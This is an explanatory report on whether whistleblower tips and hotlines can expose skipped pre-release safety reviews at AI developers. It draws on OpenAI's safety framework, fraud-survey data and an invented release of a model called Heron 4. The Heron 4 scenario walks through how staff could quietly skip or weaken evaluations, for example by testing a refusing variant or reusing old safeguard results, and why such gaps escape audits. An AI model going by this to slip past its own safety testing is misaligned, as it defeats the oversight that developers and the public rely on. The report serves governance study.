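# Tips, hotlines and departing staff as evidence that AI safety reviews were bypassed

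## What a bypassed safety review is, and who is placed to see it

Companies that build large artificial intelligence models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Some have published their rules for doing so in a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of risk. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

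A published rule does not prove that anyone followed it. Outsiders can see the finished model and any report the developer releases with it, but they can't see the weeks of testing. If someone skipped a step, the staff who were there are the most likely to know. Ordinary businesses have the same difficulty with fraud, and surveys of fraud examiners have repeatedly found that tips uncover more of it than internal audit does. A tip is a report of suspected wrongdoing from a person inside or outside the organisation, by any route, such as a word to a manager, a letter to a regulator or a call to a journalist. A hotline is a formal channel for tips, such as a telephone line, a web form or an email address, and it often accepts anonymous reports.

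Tips and the public statements of people who resign may also reveal skipped safety reviews at AI developers. Whether they can depends on what such a review consists of and who is close enough to notice when part of it is missing.

### Controls, and ways round them

A control is a step an organisation requires to prevent or catch a failure. A shop that requires two signatures on every large payment has a preventive control, because no money leaves until a second person has looked. If the shop also compares its books with its bank statement each month, it has a detective control, which can reveal a bad payment after the money has gone. AI developers use preventive controls, such as testing a model before release, and detective controls, such as watching for misuse after release.

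OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the main safety framework of the company behind ChatGPT, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks only those abilities whose harm would be immediate or irreversible. For these dangers, detection after release comes late, so preventing harm depends mostly on the review before release.

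A pre-deployment safety review consists of the tests, reports and sign-offs that a developer's own rules require before a model is released or widely used. Staff bypass the review when they skip it or depart from the required procedure without an authorised exception. Some bypasses are overrides, in which a manager uses authority to get round a control that binds everyone else. Others happen because staff forget or run out of time. The review is a preventive control, and a reporting channel is a detective control that can reveal when the review was bypassed. At OpenAI, any employee may report a suspected violation of its safety framework, and the company commits to tracking and investigating the report.

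### One framework, and which version of it

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of ability, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of threat and needs those safeguards even during development. Staff test the model and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews the write-up and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides.

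This version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But the High and Critical thresholds were still in use in November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the public safety report on that release, had a separate section for each threshold's tests.

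Checking whether a release followed the rules requires the version in force that day. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The November card, in a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, rates two models Critical for cybersecurity and describes their safeguards as the company's strongest yet. Whether that complies with the rules depends on what standard for Critical OpenAI had adopted by then.

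The meaning of "release" has also changed. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September that it was extending its reviews from external launches to some large internal ones. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was still urging OpenAI in its scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after it. Four months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review as a condition for moving a model from research to internal use, and again from internal use to the public. If an employee complains that colleagues were using an unreviewed model, whether that was a bypass or ordinary practice may depend on when it happened.

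### An invented release

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has copied OpenAI's 2025 framework word for word and wants to release a model, Heron 4, on Thursday 14 May.

Before anyone tests a model, somebody has to decide whether the rules apply. They cover every frontier model meant for outside customers, significant new agents that only staff will use, and changes such as letting customers fine-tune an old model. Smaller updates are covered only if their abilities jump unexpectedly, and doubtful cases go to the Safety Advisory Group. A review is easiest to skip entirely at this step. Suppose a product manager labels Heron 4 a minor update to Heron 3 without asking anyone. He knows the label is wrong, and so do the researchers who watched the model's scores climb during training. But nobody opened a review file, so the only record is the label on the launch ticket.

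Suppose he does ask, and the group rules that the framework covers Heron 4. A tester then has to run a suite of automated tests, each with a preset score that signals a possible crossing of a threshold. The rules require her to use the strongest settings, the best available scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), and a variant of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request. If computing time is short and she skips the cyber tests, the job log has a gap where that run should be, and she and whoever allots the computing time know why. Alternatively, she might run the cyber tests on the public version of the model, which refuses half the questions and so gets a reassuringly low score. That is also a bypass, because the rules require the other variant, but the run and its score look normal in the log, and probably only the tester could tell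 anyone what is wrong with them.

Engineers may keep training the model in the meantime. If they train it for another week and ship the newer version, the engineer who ships it will know, but the tester may never find out. The identifiers of the tested and shipped versions are stored in separate systems, and someone has to think to compare them. Even if the versions differ, the swap breaks the rules only if the extra week could plausibly have pushed Heron 4 over a threshold that no earlier safeguards work addressed.

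A report writer compiles the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read them. If he leaves out a tester's remark that a third of the cyber runs crashed, the tester could notice, but only if she sees the report. The raw results and the report both remain, but an auditor would have to compare them to find the omission.

If the cyber score is High, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack on the model by outside experts. If the experts never come, the group's own papers will contain an unanswered request. Larkfield must also write a Safeguards Report covering the ways the harm could come about, the protection against each, how well those protections work, and how much risk remains. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones, so an engineer who pastes in the filter results from Heron 3 is not obviously doing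 wrong. The engineer knows whether anyone has tried the filter on Heron 4, but the report looks complete except that its test dates fall before Heron 4 existed.

The rules on sign-off are the least clear. In OpenAI's text, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group has no power to "filibuster". This could mean only that the group cannot block a release by delaying its review, or it could mean that the chief executive need not consult the group at all. If a member first hears of Heron 4 from the newspapers, that is a bypass on the first reading but not on the second. In its November post, OpenAI is looser still, writing that it may review its determinations with the group. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the group and the group's decision and reasoning, so a release that never reached the group would leave nothing in those records, although the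 company also promises to publish its reasons for major deployments. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision, but no release has to wait for either of them. Every covered model undergoes the automated tests before deployment, with no comparable exception.

Last, an engineer puts the model on the servers. If the group recommended release on condition that a monitor screen requests for help with hacking, she is the one who would know if the monitor was turned on only after release. For models at the High level, OpenAI's security rules call for every change to its systems to be logged and for more than one person to approve critical changes, so this omission should leave a record with a time and a name.

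### What an auditor's sample misses

An auditor who starts from Larkfield's review files can find defects only in reviews that have a file. Suppose there are 40 files and she pulls 10 at random. If one of the 40 lacks its Safeguards Report, she has a 25% chance of drawing it, and she can make that certain by reading them all. But if the product manager used his label to keep Heron 4 out of the process, it has no file, and she has no chance of finding it even if she reads all 40.

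She can do better by starting with the list of models that customers can use and asking for the file behind each one. This method turns up Heron 4, but it helps much less with files that look complete. Outsiders reading a public system card face the same limit. They would notice a missing chapter on cybersecurity, but not that the tester had used the wrong variant.

The tester can close that gap by naming the tests, the model version and the week, so the auditor knows which log to pull. This is why a person who was present can be more useful than a larger sample. But the tester may not know that another team ran the cyber tests, or that the Safety Advisory Group had ruled the model out of scope. She may also have missed an authorised exception. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if it publicly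 acknowledges the change and meets other conditions. Employees can check some of this by requesting a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though the company may limit access to highly sensitive information.

### Four kinds of claim

People who leave an AI developer, or complain about one, make very different statements, but press coverage tends to call them all "safety concerns". It helps to sort them by what they assert.

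| Kind of claim | What the speaker asserts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement claim | The company's aims, pace or culture are wrong; the speaker names no particular review | "Larkfield cares more about beating its rivals than about what its models can do." |
| Pressure claim | A review took place, but managers rushed it or starved it of staff or computing power | "We got four days for tests that took three weeks last time." |
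| Overrule claim | Reviewers objected and someone in authority went ahead | "The advisory group told the chief executive to wait, and he released Heron 4 anyway." |
| Skip claim | Staff did not perform a particular required step | "Nobody ran the cyber tests on Heron 4 before 14 May." |

Only a claim that the company skipped part of a review directly alleges a bypass. A claim that the company made the wrong safety decision may be true, and may matter much more than any single missed test, but it can be deserved even when the company followed all its rules.

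A pressure claim alleges a bypass only where the rules set a minimum amount of time or testing. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum number of days. It makes leadership responsible for resourcing the work but doesn't specify an amount, and it provides a fast track for urgent cases. It does require a fixed suite of tests. "We got four days" can therefore be true even if the review fully complied with the framework. "We got four days, so we ran half the suite" includes a skip claim, and an auditor should ask which tests were left out.

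Whether a claim that safety reviewers were overruled describes a bypass depends on who had the authority to proceed. Larkfield's chief executive had it, because the rules that Larkfield copied give leadership the final decision. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, but this is a criticism of the rule, not an allegation that anyone broke it. At a company with different rules, the same claim could describe a violation. In a February post on its own framework, Google DeepMind (2025) made general release conditional on a governance body's approval of the safety case, a written argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google (2026) likewise describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. An executive who shipped a model against the decision of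 a body with that power would be bypassing the review, unless the rules gave him some further right to do so.

A claim that a step was skipped can still be wrong, for any of the reasons that limit what the tester can see. But it includes the step, the model and usually a date, so an investigator knows where to look. For Heron 4, that means the job log for the weeks before 14 May and any ruling by the advisory group on whether the tests applied.

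## Surveys of fraud examiners and employees

Much of the evidence that insiders expose wrongdoing comes from research on fraud. The longest-running source is the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, which has published 14 surveys of fraud cases since 1996. In every survey, tips were the most common way frauds were discovered. They accounted for 43% of cases in the latest, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). How well that figure applies to AI developers depends partly on how ACFE arrived at it.

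### A survey of solved cases

ACFE ran the survey online from July to September 2025 and opened it to Certified Fraud Examiners, who hold its professional qualification. It asked them to describe the largest case of occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud means using one's job for personal gain by deliberately misusing the employer's resources, for example by paying invoices from a company one secretly owns or taking bribes from a supplier. The investigation had to be over, and the respondent had to be reasonably sure who the culprit was. ACFE received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable.

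These rules exclude frauds that nobody noticed and frauds where an executive shut down the investigation halfway. Small frauds are probably underrepresented too, because an examiner who had handled 20 cases could describe only the biggest. ACFE concedes that its data don't represent every fraud in the world. It also has an interest in the subject, since one use it suggests for the report is to "sell fraud prevention to management and clients". Still, an investigator usually knows how a case began, which is enough to answer the survey's question about detection.

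Internal audit was a distant second to tips, uncovering 15% of the frauds, followed by management review at 13%. No other method uncovered more than 5%. External auditors were the first to find only 2%, although 83% of the victim organisations had their accounts audited. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, and 14% were anonymous.

The share of frauds detected by tips changes little between editions. It was 42% in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* and 43% in *Occupational Fraud 2024*. It varies more by region. In the 2026 data, it ranges from 54% in Latin America and the Caribbean to 36% in the United States and Canada, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Management review is the second most common detection method there, at 17%.

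Some of the frauds resembled a bypassed safety review. In 19% of cases, examiners told ACFE that the main weakness was an override of existing controls. ACFE's category must cover more than managers using their authority to get around controls, because examiners chose it about as often when the culprit was a junior employee as when it was an owner or executive. Rank does seem to affect how long a fraud lasts. Schemes by owners and executives ran for a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 14 for managers and 8 for staff. Subordinates may be afraid to speak up or unable to see what their bosses are doing, or executives may be better at hiding things. The survey can't separate these explanations, but any of them would also make a shortcut ordered by an executive slower to surface than one a tester took on her own.

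### What 43% means

The 43% is the share of detected frauds that a tip revealed first. The share of all frauds that tips reveal must be lower, because some frauds are never detected.

If one in three frauds is ever detected, which is close to a published estimate for corporate fraud, then 100 out of 300 are detected and 200 are not. Tips are the first sign of 43 of the 100 detected frauds and internal audit of 15, so tips reveal about 14% of all 300 frauds and internal audit 5%. These percentages depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. Tips would reveal about 22% of all frauds if half were detected, and about 4% if only one in ten were.

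Even the 14% may understate the share of frauds that somebody reported. Employees may have sent warnings about some of the 200 that stayed hidden, with nobody following them up. The survey can't measure how often that happened.

The 43% also doesn't measure how trustworthy tips are. The examiners started from frauds they had already established and looked back at how each was detected, so every tip in the data was right. For every 43 tips that exposed a fraud, the companies might have received 50 tips in total, or 500. Only a company's own records can show its substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports that turn out to be wholly or partly true. If an auditor at the invented developer Larkfield gets an anonymous email claiming that nobody ran the cyber tests on Heron 4, she can't infer from ACFE's figure that the claim has a 43% chance of being true.

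### Tips against internal audit

The comparison with internal audit seems to reflect badly on auditors, and a lack of audit departments doesn't explain it. ACFE found that 80% of the victim organisations had an internal audit department at the time of the fraud, slightly more than the 73% that had a hotline.

But counting frauds by how they were first detected credits only whoever raised the alarm. Suppose a payroll clerk tells an auditor that she keeps paying a man nobody has met, and the auditor spends two months investigating and finds eleven invented workers. This counts as a tip, although the clerk's suspicion would have stayed unproven without the auditor. Such cases may be common, since the ACFE lists internal audit among the places where whistleblowers report their suspicions. Auditors may also deter theft, which a count of detected frauds can't show, and catching fraud is only part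 of their job.

The mix of respondents could bias the result in either direction. Internal auditors made up 22% of them, and the largest case an auditor has worked on may well be one that an audit uncovered. Fraud investigators made up 39%, and companies tend to hand tips to them. ACFE doesn't break down the detection figures by respondents' jobs, so it's unclear which effect is stronger.

The case counts in the 2026 report also don't fit its headline chart. They appear in a table of losses by detection method at the end of the detection chapter. In the 2024 edition, the same table fits the chart well.

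| Edition and source of the figures | Tips | Internal audit | Tip cases per audit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, detection chart | 43% | 14% | 3.1 |
| 2024, table of losses | 716 cases (44%) | 238 cases (14%) | 3.0 |
| 2026, detection chart | 43% | 15% | 2.9 |
| 2026, table of losses | 341 cases (33%) | 162 cases (16%) | 2.1 |

Missing loss figures can't be the whole explanation. The 2026 table has only 1,044 cases, whereas a similar table in the same report, which sorts losses by size of organisation, has 2,109. If tips accounted for 43% of those, there should be around 900 tip cases. The dollar figures don't match either. The table gives a median loss of $138,000 both for frauds revealed by tips and for those revealed by internal audit, but no method in the chapter's own chart of losses has that median. The table and the charts apparently draw on different sets of cases, and ACFE doesn't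 explain why. Tips come first on either count, but it is only safe to say that they lead by two or three to one.

For an AI developer, the relevant lead over internal audit is smaller still, because about a third of the tips came from customers, vendors and other outsiders. These people deal with a company's invoices and deliveries and can notice problems with them, but an AI developer's customers don't see its safety tests. Employee tips alone revealed roughly 24% of the detected frauds (55% of 43%), still well above internal audit's 15%. Using the case numbers in the table of losses, though, employee tips would account for about 188 cases, only slightly more than internal audit's 162. Some of the anonymous tips presumably came from employees too, so both estimates for employee tips are a little low.

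Tips aren't especially quick. Frauds revealed by a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, the same as those revealed by internal audit, compared with 7 months for automated transaction monitoring and 6 for surveillance. A safety review is supposed to happen before a model's release, so a tip that arrives a year later is too late to prevent the release, though it can still show that someone skipped the review.

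### Whether hotlines help

In ACFE's 2026 survey, the median fraud loss was $100,000 at organisations with a hotline and $150,000 at those without. The report's table of controls gives a median fraud duration of 12 months with a hotline and 17 months without. Its detection chapter gives 11 months for organisations with "formal reporting mechanisms" and 17 months for those without, and ACFE does not explain the one-month difference. The gap in losses has narrowed since 2022, when the medians were $100,000 with a hotline and $200,000 without.

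Organisations with hotlines had median losses 33% lower than those without, but they also differ in many other ways, so the hotlines may not account for the whole difference. In the 2026 survey, 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones. The larger organisations were also more than three times as likely to carry out surprise audits and to monitor their data for signs of fraud, and both of those controls are associated with a bigger reduction in losses than hotlines are. All 18 controls that ACFE studied are associated with lower median losses. Even employee support programmes, which offer help such as counselling, are associated with losses 36% lower. Counselling might persuade a few people not to steal, but it seems unlikely to catch an embezzler early. It is more likely that well-run organisations have smaller frauds and also offer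 counselling and hotlines.

The comparison also leaves out every organisation whose frauds are still running, so a thief who is never caught at a company without a hotline doesn't lengthen the 17-month median. A convincing test would give hotlines to randomly chosen subsidiaries of a large company and compare them with the other subsidiaries a few years later. A weaker test would follow the same companies before and after they set up a hotline.

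The 2022 edition has a more direct measure of whether hotlines bring in tips. ACFE found that tips revealed 47% of the frauds at organisations with hotlines and 31% at those without. Size complicates this comparison too, since tips revealed a smaller share of frauds at small organisations than at large ones. Still, the 31% means that many people find someone to tell even without a hotline. In 2024 ACFE reported that 53% of tips had come through a formal channel. People who used another route most often told their direct supervisor.

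### How many people see something and say nothing

Fraud examiners hear from the people who spoke up, so finding out how many stayed silent requires surveying employees in general. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an association that studies workplace conduct, has done this since 1994. ECI's report *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) draws on an online panel survey of 75,495 employees in 42 countries, conducted between August 2022 and January 2023.

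Across countries, a median of 65% of employees had seen at least one act in the past year that they considered a breach of the law or of their organisation's standards. Of those, a median of 72% had reported it, and a median of 46% of those who reported believed that they had suffered retaliation. Multiplying medians gives only a rough picture, but out of 100 employees, about 65 saw something, 18 kept quiet, 47 reported it, and 22 of those 47 believed that they had suffered retaliation.

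The 65% figure measures what employees believed, since ECI asked about 26 kinds of misconduct and didn't check whether any of it had happened. The Institute of Business Ethics and the Compliance Institute surveyed over 12,000 employees in 16 countries and found that only 25% had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity in the last year, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). Much of the gap may come from the questions, because a person given a list of 26 items is more likely to find one that fits.

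In Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on more than 1.2 million employee responses at 98 companies, half of the people who witnessed misconduct didn't report it, compared with 28% in ECI's survey. Unless the staff of AI developers are unusual, between a quarter and a half of those who see a breach won't report it.

Fear of retaliation is an obvious reason to keep quiet, and retaliation doesn't look like a passing problem. Among American workers who had reported misconduct, the share who experienced it rose from 22% in 2013 to 44% by the time of ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). ECI, citing its own earlier research, says the first acts come within three weeks of the report, so an employee may face retaliation before she knows whether anyone has looked into her concern. Seniority doesn't seem to help much. In the accounting firm EY's *Global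 Integrity Report*, 43% of board members had kept quiet about a concern over misconduct in the last two years, compared with 19% of employees. Board members may hear about more things worth reporting, but four in ten also said they had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for a report.

ECI's survey is also relevant to complaints that managers rushed a review. In the median country, 28% of employees felt pressure to compromise standards, and 84% of those had also seen misconduct. If the medians can be combined, about 58% of the other employees had seen misconduct. So pressure and misconduct tend to occur together, although employees who are fed up with their employer may be more likely to say yes to both questions. A tester's complaint that she had four days for three weeks of work is a reason to check for missing tests, but it is weak evidence that any are missing.

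### What has to hold for a safety review

None of these surveys is about AI developers. ACFE's has 91 cases from technology firms, and the main culprit worked in research and development in only 15 of its cases across all industries. Its finding applies to skipped safety reviews only by analogy, and the strength of that analogy depends on how closely skipping a review resembles theft.

Before anyone can report a breach, someone has to recognise it. People who know nothing about accounting can often spot signs of fraud. In 84% of ACFE's cases the culprit had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, most commonly living beyond his means. Skipping a cyber test brings in no money to spend, so colleagues wouldn't see that sign. If Larkfield's tester ran those tests on the wrong version of Heron 4, she is the person most likely to know. Her report would be close to a confession, and confessions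 revealed 1% of the frauds in the survey. She would have more to report and less to be ashamed of if her manager had told her to do it. A colleague could also notice, provided that he knows which version the rules require.

Training might give him that knowledge, but ACFE's evidence for training is weaker than it looks. ACFE reports that employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that led to detection. This appears to be based on the fact that 71% of the employees who sent such tips had the training and 29% didn't. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so even if training made no difference, roughly 67% of those employees would be expected to have had it. The real effect could be quite small. Teaching staff what a safety framework requires is still sensible, since they can't report a breach of a rule they don't know about,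 but this survey doesn't show that it would produce many more tips.

There must also be a rule to break, which is hardly ever in doubt with fraud. Examiners named a lack of internal controls more often than any other weakness, in 33% of cases, but theft is illegal even at a company with no controls. A hasty safety review is a breach only if the developer's framework forbids it, and OpenAI's framework doesn't address testing time and is unclear on sign-off. The vaguer the rules, the larger the share of reports that will be sincere complaints about decisions the company was entitled to make.

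Whistleblowers in ACFE's survey who took their suspicions to a person rather than a formal channel went to their direct supervisor 32% of the time, more than to anyone else. That is fine if the culprit is a coworker, but a supervisor who ordered the shortcut has the most reason to bury the report. Reviews of a new model are especially exposed to this problem because the decision to release it is made near the top, and the people who run the tests may work for the people who want it released. The report needs to reach someone who doesn't answer to whoever approved the release and who can pull the test logs, such as a board committee or a regulator. The long duration of executive fraud suggests, but doesn't prove, that misconduct continues longer when reports don't reach such a person. Putting a board in charge of the channel doesn't guarantee that it will act on reports, given how many board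 members in EY's survey kept quiet about their own concerns.

The biggest difference between fraud and a skipped safety test is that fraud usually leaves a financial loss, which someone may eventually notice in the accounts even if no one reports it. Account reconciliation and document examination each revealed 5% of ACFE's cases, and another 4% came to light by accident. A skipped test may leave no comparable loss. If Heron 4 goes on sale, customers like it, and the untested ability does no visible harm, no one has a reason to investigate. An auditor could find the gap in the job log, but only if she had some reason to open the log for that week.

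Tips matter more at AI developers because a skipped review has so few other ways to surface, and they could easily account for a larger share of discoveries than the 43% they account for in fraud. That share would offer less reassurance, though, because it excludes breaches that never come to light. Suppose developers skip 100 required steps and 10 are discovered, 9 of them because an employee spoke up. In a survey like ACFE's, tips would account for 90% of first detections, although they caught only 9 of the 100 breaches.

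## Studies of hotline records, lawsuits and staff departures

Surveys depend on what examiners and employees remember and are willing to share. Other researchers have used court filings, hotline logs and staff reviews of employers. These records have gaps too, and some belong to companies that sell hotlines. But they can cover things ACFE's survey leaves out, such as tips that led nowhere and frauds that nobody caught at the time.

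### Who exposes fraud at large companies

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; final version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies became public. They started with 2,171 class actions (lawsuits that shareholders bring as a group) from 1996 to 2004. They kept only those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed weak cases, including any that a judge dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. The remaining 216 are still allegations, because companies settle such suits before a verdict and almost never admit wrongdoing.

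For each case, the economists read about 800 news articles to work out who had first prompted the revelation. This wasn't always the person who became famous for it. The press called Sherron Watkins the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but the economists credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. A year after first classifying the cases, they classified them all again without consulting their earlier answers. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the dates they had picked, which suggests that they usually picked the right ones.

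Managers or boards revealed 64 of the frauds at their own companies. Employees revealed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, slightly more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 22, analysts 21, journalists 20, industry regulators and other agencies 20, and auditors 16. But 17 of the short sellers' 22 cases are guesses, which the economists credited to them only because bets against the shares had been unusually heavy beforehand.

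Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under American law, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In three settled cases, the rewards were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The government pays for much of the country's health care, and employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Rewards might also attract false claims, but Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous suits in health care than in other industries. The gap in employee reporting remained after they accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in an industry. However, the percentages imply only about 17 health care cases, seven of them revealed by employees, so the gap would have been considerably narrower if employees had revealed a few fewer.

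Legal protection showed no sign of a similar effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report accounting fraud, yet their share of revelations fell from 18% before the act to 13% after it. The economists had little more than two years of data from after the act, so this is weak evidence that protection failed. One plausible reason it might fail, they suggest, is that a law can stop a company from firing someone without stopping colleagues from shunning her or managers from passing her over. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, pushed out or given a much smaller role.

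In one case that began with safety, George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, ran into misconduct by management while trying to maintain operating standards. He alienated his co-workers, apparently took a payment to leave, and later said he wouldn't blow the whistle again. His case is in the data because shareholders sued. A study built on shareholder lawsuits will miss a skipped safety check if the company's shares don't fall.

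### Why the surveys credit employees with more

ACFE's 43% and the economists' 17% measure different things. The 43% includes tips from people who weren't employees, and employee tips revealed only about 24% of ACFE's frauds. The 17% leaves out frauds that companies revealed themselves. Employees revealed 12% of all 216 frauds in that study, so comparing 24% with 12% is fairer.

The kind of fraud probably explains some of the remaining difference. Most employers want to know if a clerk is stealing from them, so a tip to a manager has a good chance of working. In the class actions, shareholders accused the company itself of misleading them, and the managers who would receive a tip may have been responsible.

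The two sources also record different moments. ACFE asks how a case first came to light inside the organisation, whereas the economists looked for the first public revelation. If an accountant tells the board about inflated sales and the board quietly corrects the books, ACFE could count the case as a tip, but there may never be a class action. The economists could also miss an employee who secretly talked to a reporter. They credited a newspaper only when its article cited no other source, not even an anonymous employee, but they concede that they must have missed some hidden tips.

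Company size also affects who uncovers a fraud first. Analysts, short sellers and business reporters watch a company with billions in assets, and any of them may find a fraud before an employee speaks. A family firm with 60 workers doesn't get this scrutiny. An AI developer may have plenty of reporters watching it, but it has no short sellers if its shares aren't publicly traded.

Skipping a safety review to release a model sooner benefits the company, at least at first, so in that respect it is more like misleading shareholders than stealing from the company. Suppose the tester at Larkfield tells a board committee that nobody ran the cyber tests on Heron 4, and the committee has them run before release. Her tip has worked, but the only evidence is in Larkfield's own records. Studies of public scandals therefore undercount the bypassed reviews that employees reveal, and may miss the ones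 where reporting worked best.

### Estimating the frauds nobody found

Enron's collapse also made it possible to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too, and about a fifth of large listed American companies had to find a new auditor. The new auditors didn't want to take on another fraudulent client, and journalists and short sellers were looking for the next scandal, so Andersen's former clients received far more scrutiny than other companies.

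Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this as a natural experiment. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their frauds. If so, the share of former clients caught is the true rate of fraud, and the share of other companies caught is the part of it that normally comes to light. Dividing the second by the first gives the detection rate:

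detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

The economists compared 353 former clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001, when the scrutiny started, and came to light by the end of 2003. For each of four measures of misconduct, they published the total number of cases and the detection rate, which together give the counts below.

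| Measure of misconduct | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Class actions for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Accounting enforcement by the US markets regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

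Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because a new auditor is well placed to find bad accounting but not, for example, a secret agreement to fix prices. Pooling those two measures gives a detection rate of 33%, or about one fraud in three, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The earlier estimate of the share of all frauds that tips reveal used this rate.

The evidence mostly supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies. The economists found no statistically significant excess of misconduct among them before the collapse on any of eight measures. Over three years, 16.4% of Andersen's clients corrected their accounts, compared with 13.7% of other companies, but the difference could be due to chance. If the difference was real, the estimated detection rate for such corrections would rise from 34% to about 40%. The economists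 repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention to former Andersen clients should have faded. Those clients were then no more likely than other companies to correct their accounts. They still faced somewhat more class actions, but that difference could also be due to chance.

The economists acknowledge that scrutiny almost certainly didn't expose every fraud at former Andersen clients, which would make the true detection rate lower than their estimate. A company that corrects its accounts also hasn't necessarily committed fraud. The frauds exposed by auditors are a closer measure of fraud, but there are only 21 of them. Other methods give very different answers. The economists cite a model by Zakolyukina in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation is detected. A third is a reasonable working figure for the share of corporate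 fraud that is detected, but it could be well off.

There is no reason to expect the same figure for skipped safety reviews. Estimating their detection rate would take a similar chance event. Suppose a contractor that tests models for several AI developers goes bankrupt, and its successors check the logs behind all its past work. If they find missing tests in 6 of 20 releases, and the clients of other contractors disclose missing tests in 2 of 20 releases over the same period, the estimated detection rate would be about one in three. The estimate would be very rough because it covers so few releases, but it would be the first to include bypasses that nobody reported.

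### Why a high number of reports can be a good sign

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested whether companies with more hotline reports have more problems, using nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The reports came from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other organisations, according to an interview with Welch on JD Supra, a legal publishing site.

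Companies that used their internal whistleblowing systems more had fewer legal problems, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ, was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less paid in settlements. The association was stronger over three years. These effects are modest. For example, a company with 50 pending lawsuits would have about 48 instead.

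A high number of hotline reports can be good news because it depends on both how many problems a company has and how many of them people report. Suppose Larkfield has 40 problems in a year and its staff report 30, while a rival has 60 and its staff report 12. The rival gets fewer reports, but its managers haven't heard about 48 problems, compared with 10 at Larkfield, and unreported problems are more likely to end in a lawsuit. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compare a company with many reports to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table.

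The association doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. The magazine Internal Auditor quotes Stubben and Welch as finding that companies with weak governance and weak internal controls use their reporting systems less. Well-run companies may therefore receive more reports and fewer lawsuits without one causing the other. Companies growing rapidly also use their systems less, so a low number of reports at a leading AI developer could result from its rapid growth and isn't good evidence that staff have seen nothing wrong.

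The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a corporate regulator outside the hotline business, also found that companies with more mature whistleblowing practices generally received more reports per employee. ASIC (2025) found that 58% of the companies it reviewed had not asked employees for feedback on their whistleblowing programme or culture in the past year. These companies may have little idea how many people kept quiet.

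All this applies to a company's total number of reports over a year, not to a cluster of reports on one subject. If five people at Larkfield separately report in the same week that Heron 4 missed its cyber tests, the company has a healthy reporting culture, but Heron 4 quite possibly did miss the tests.

### What a hotline benchmark can tell an auditor

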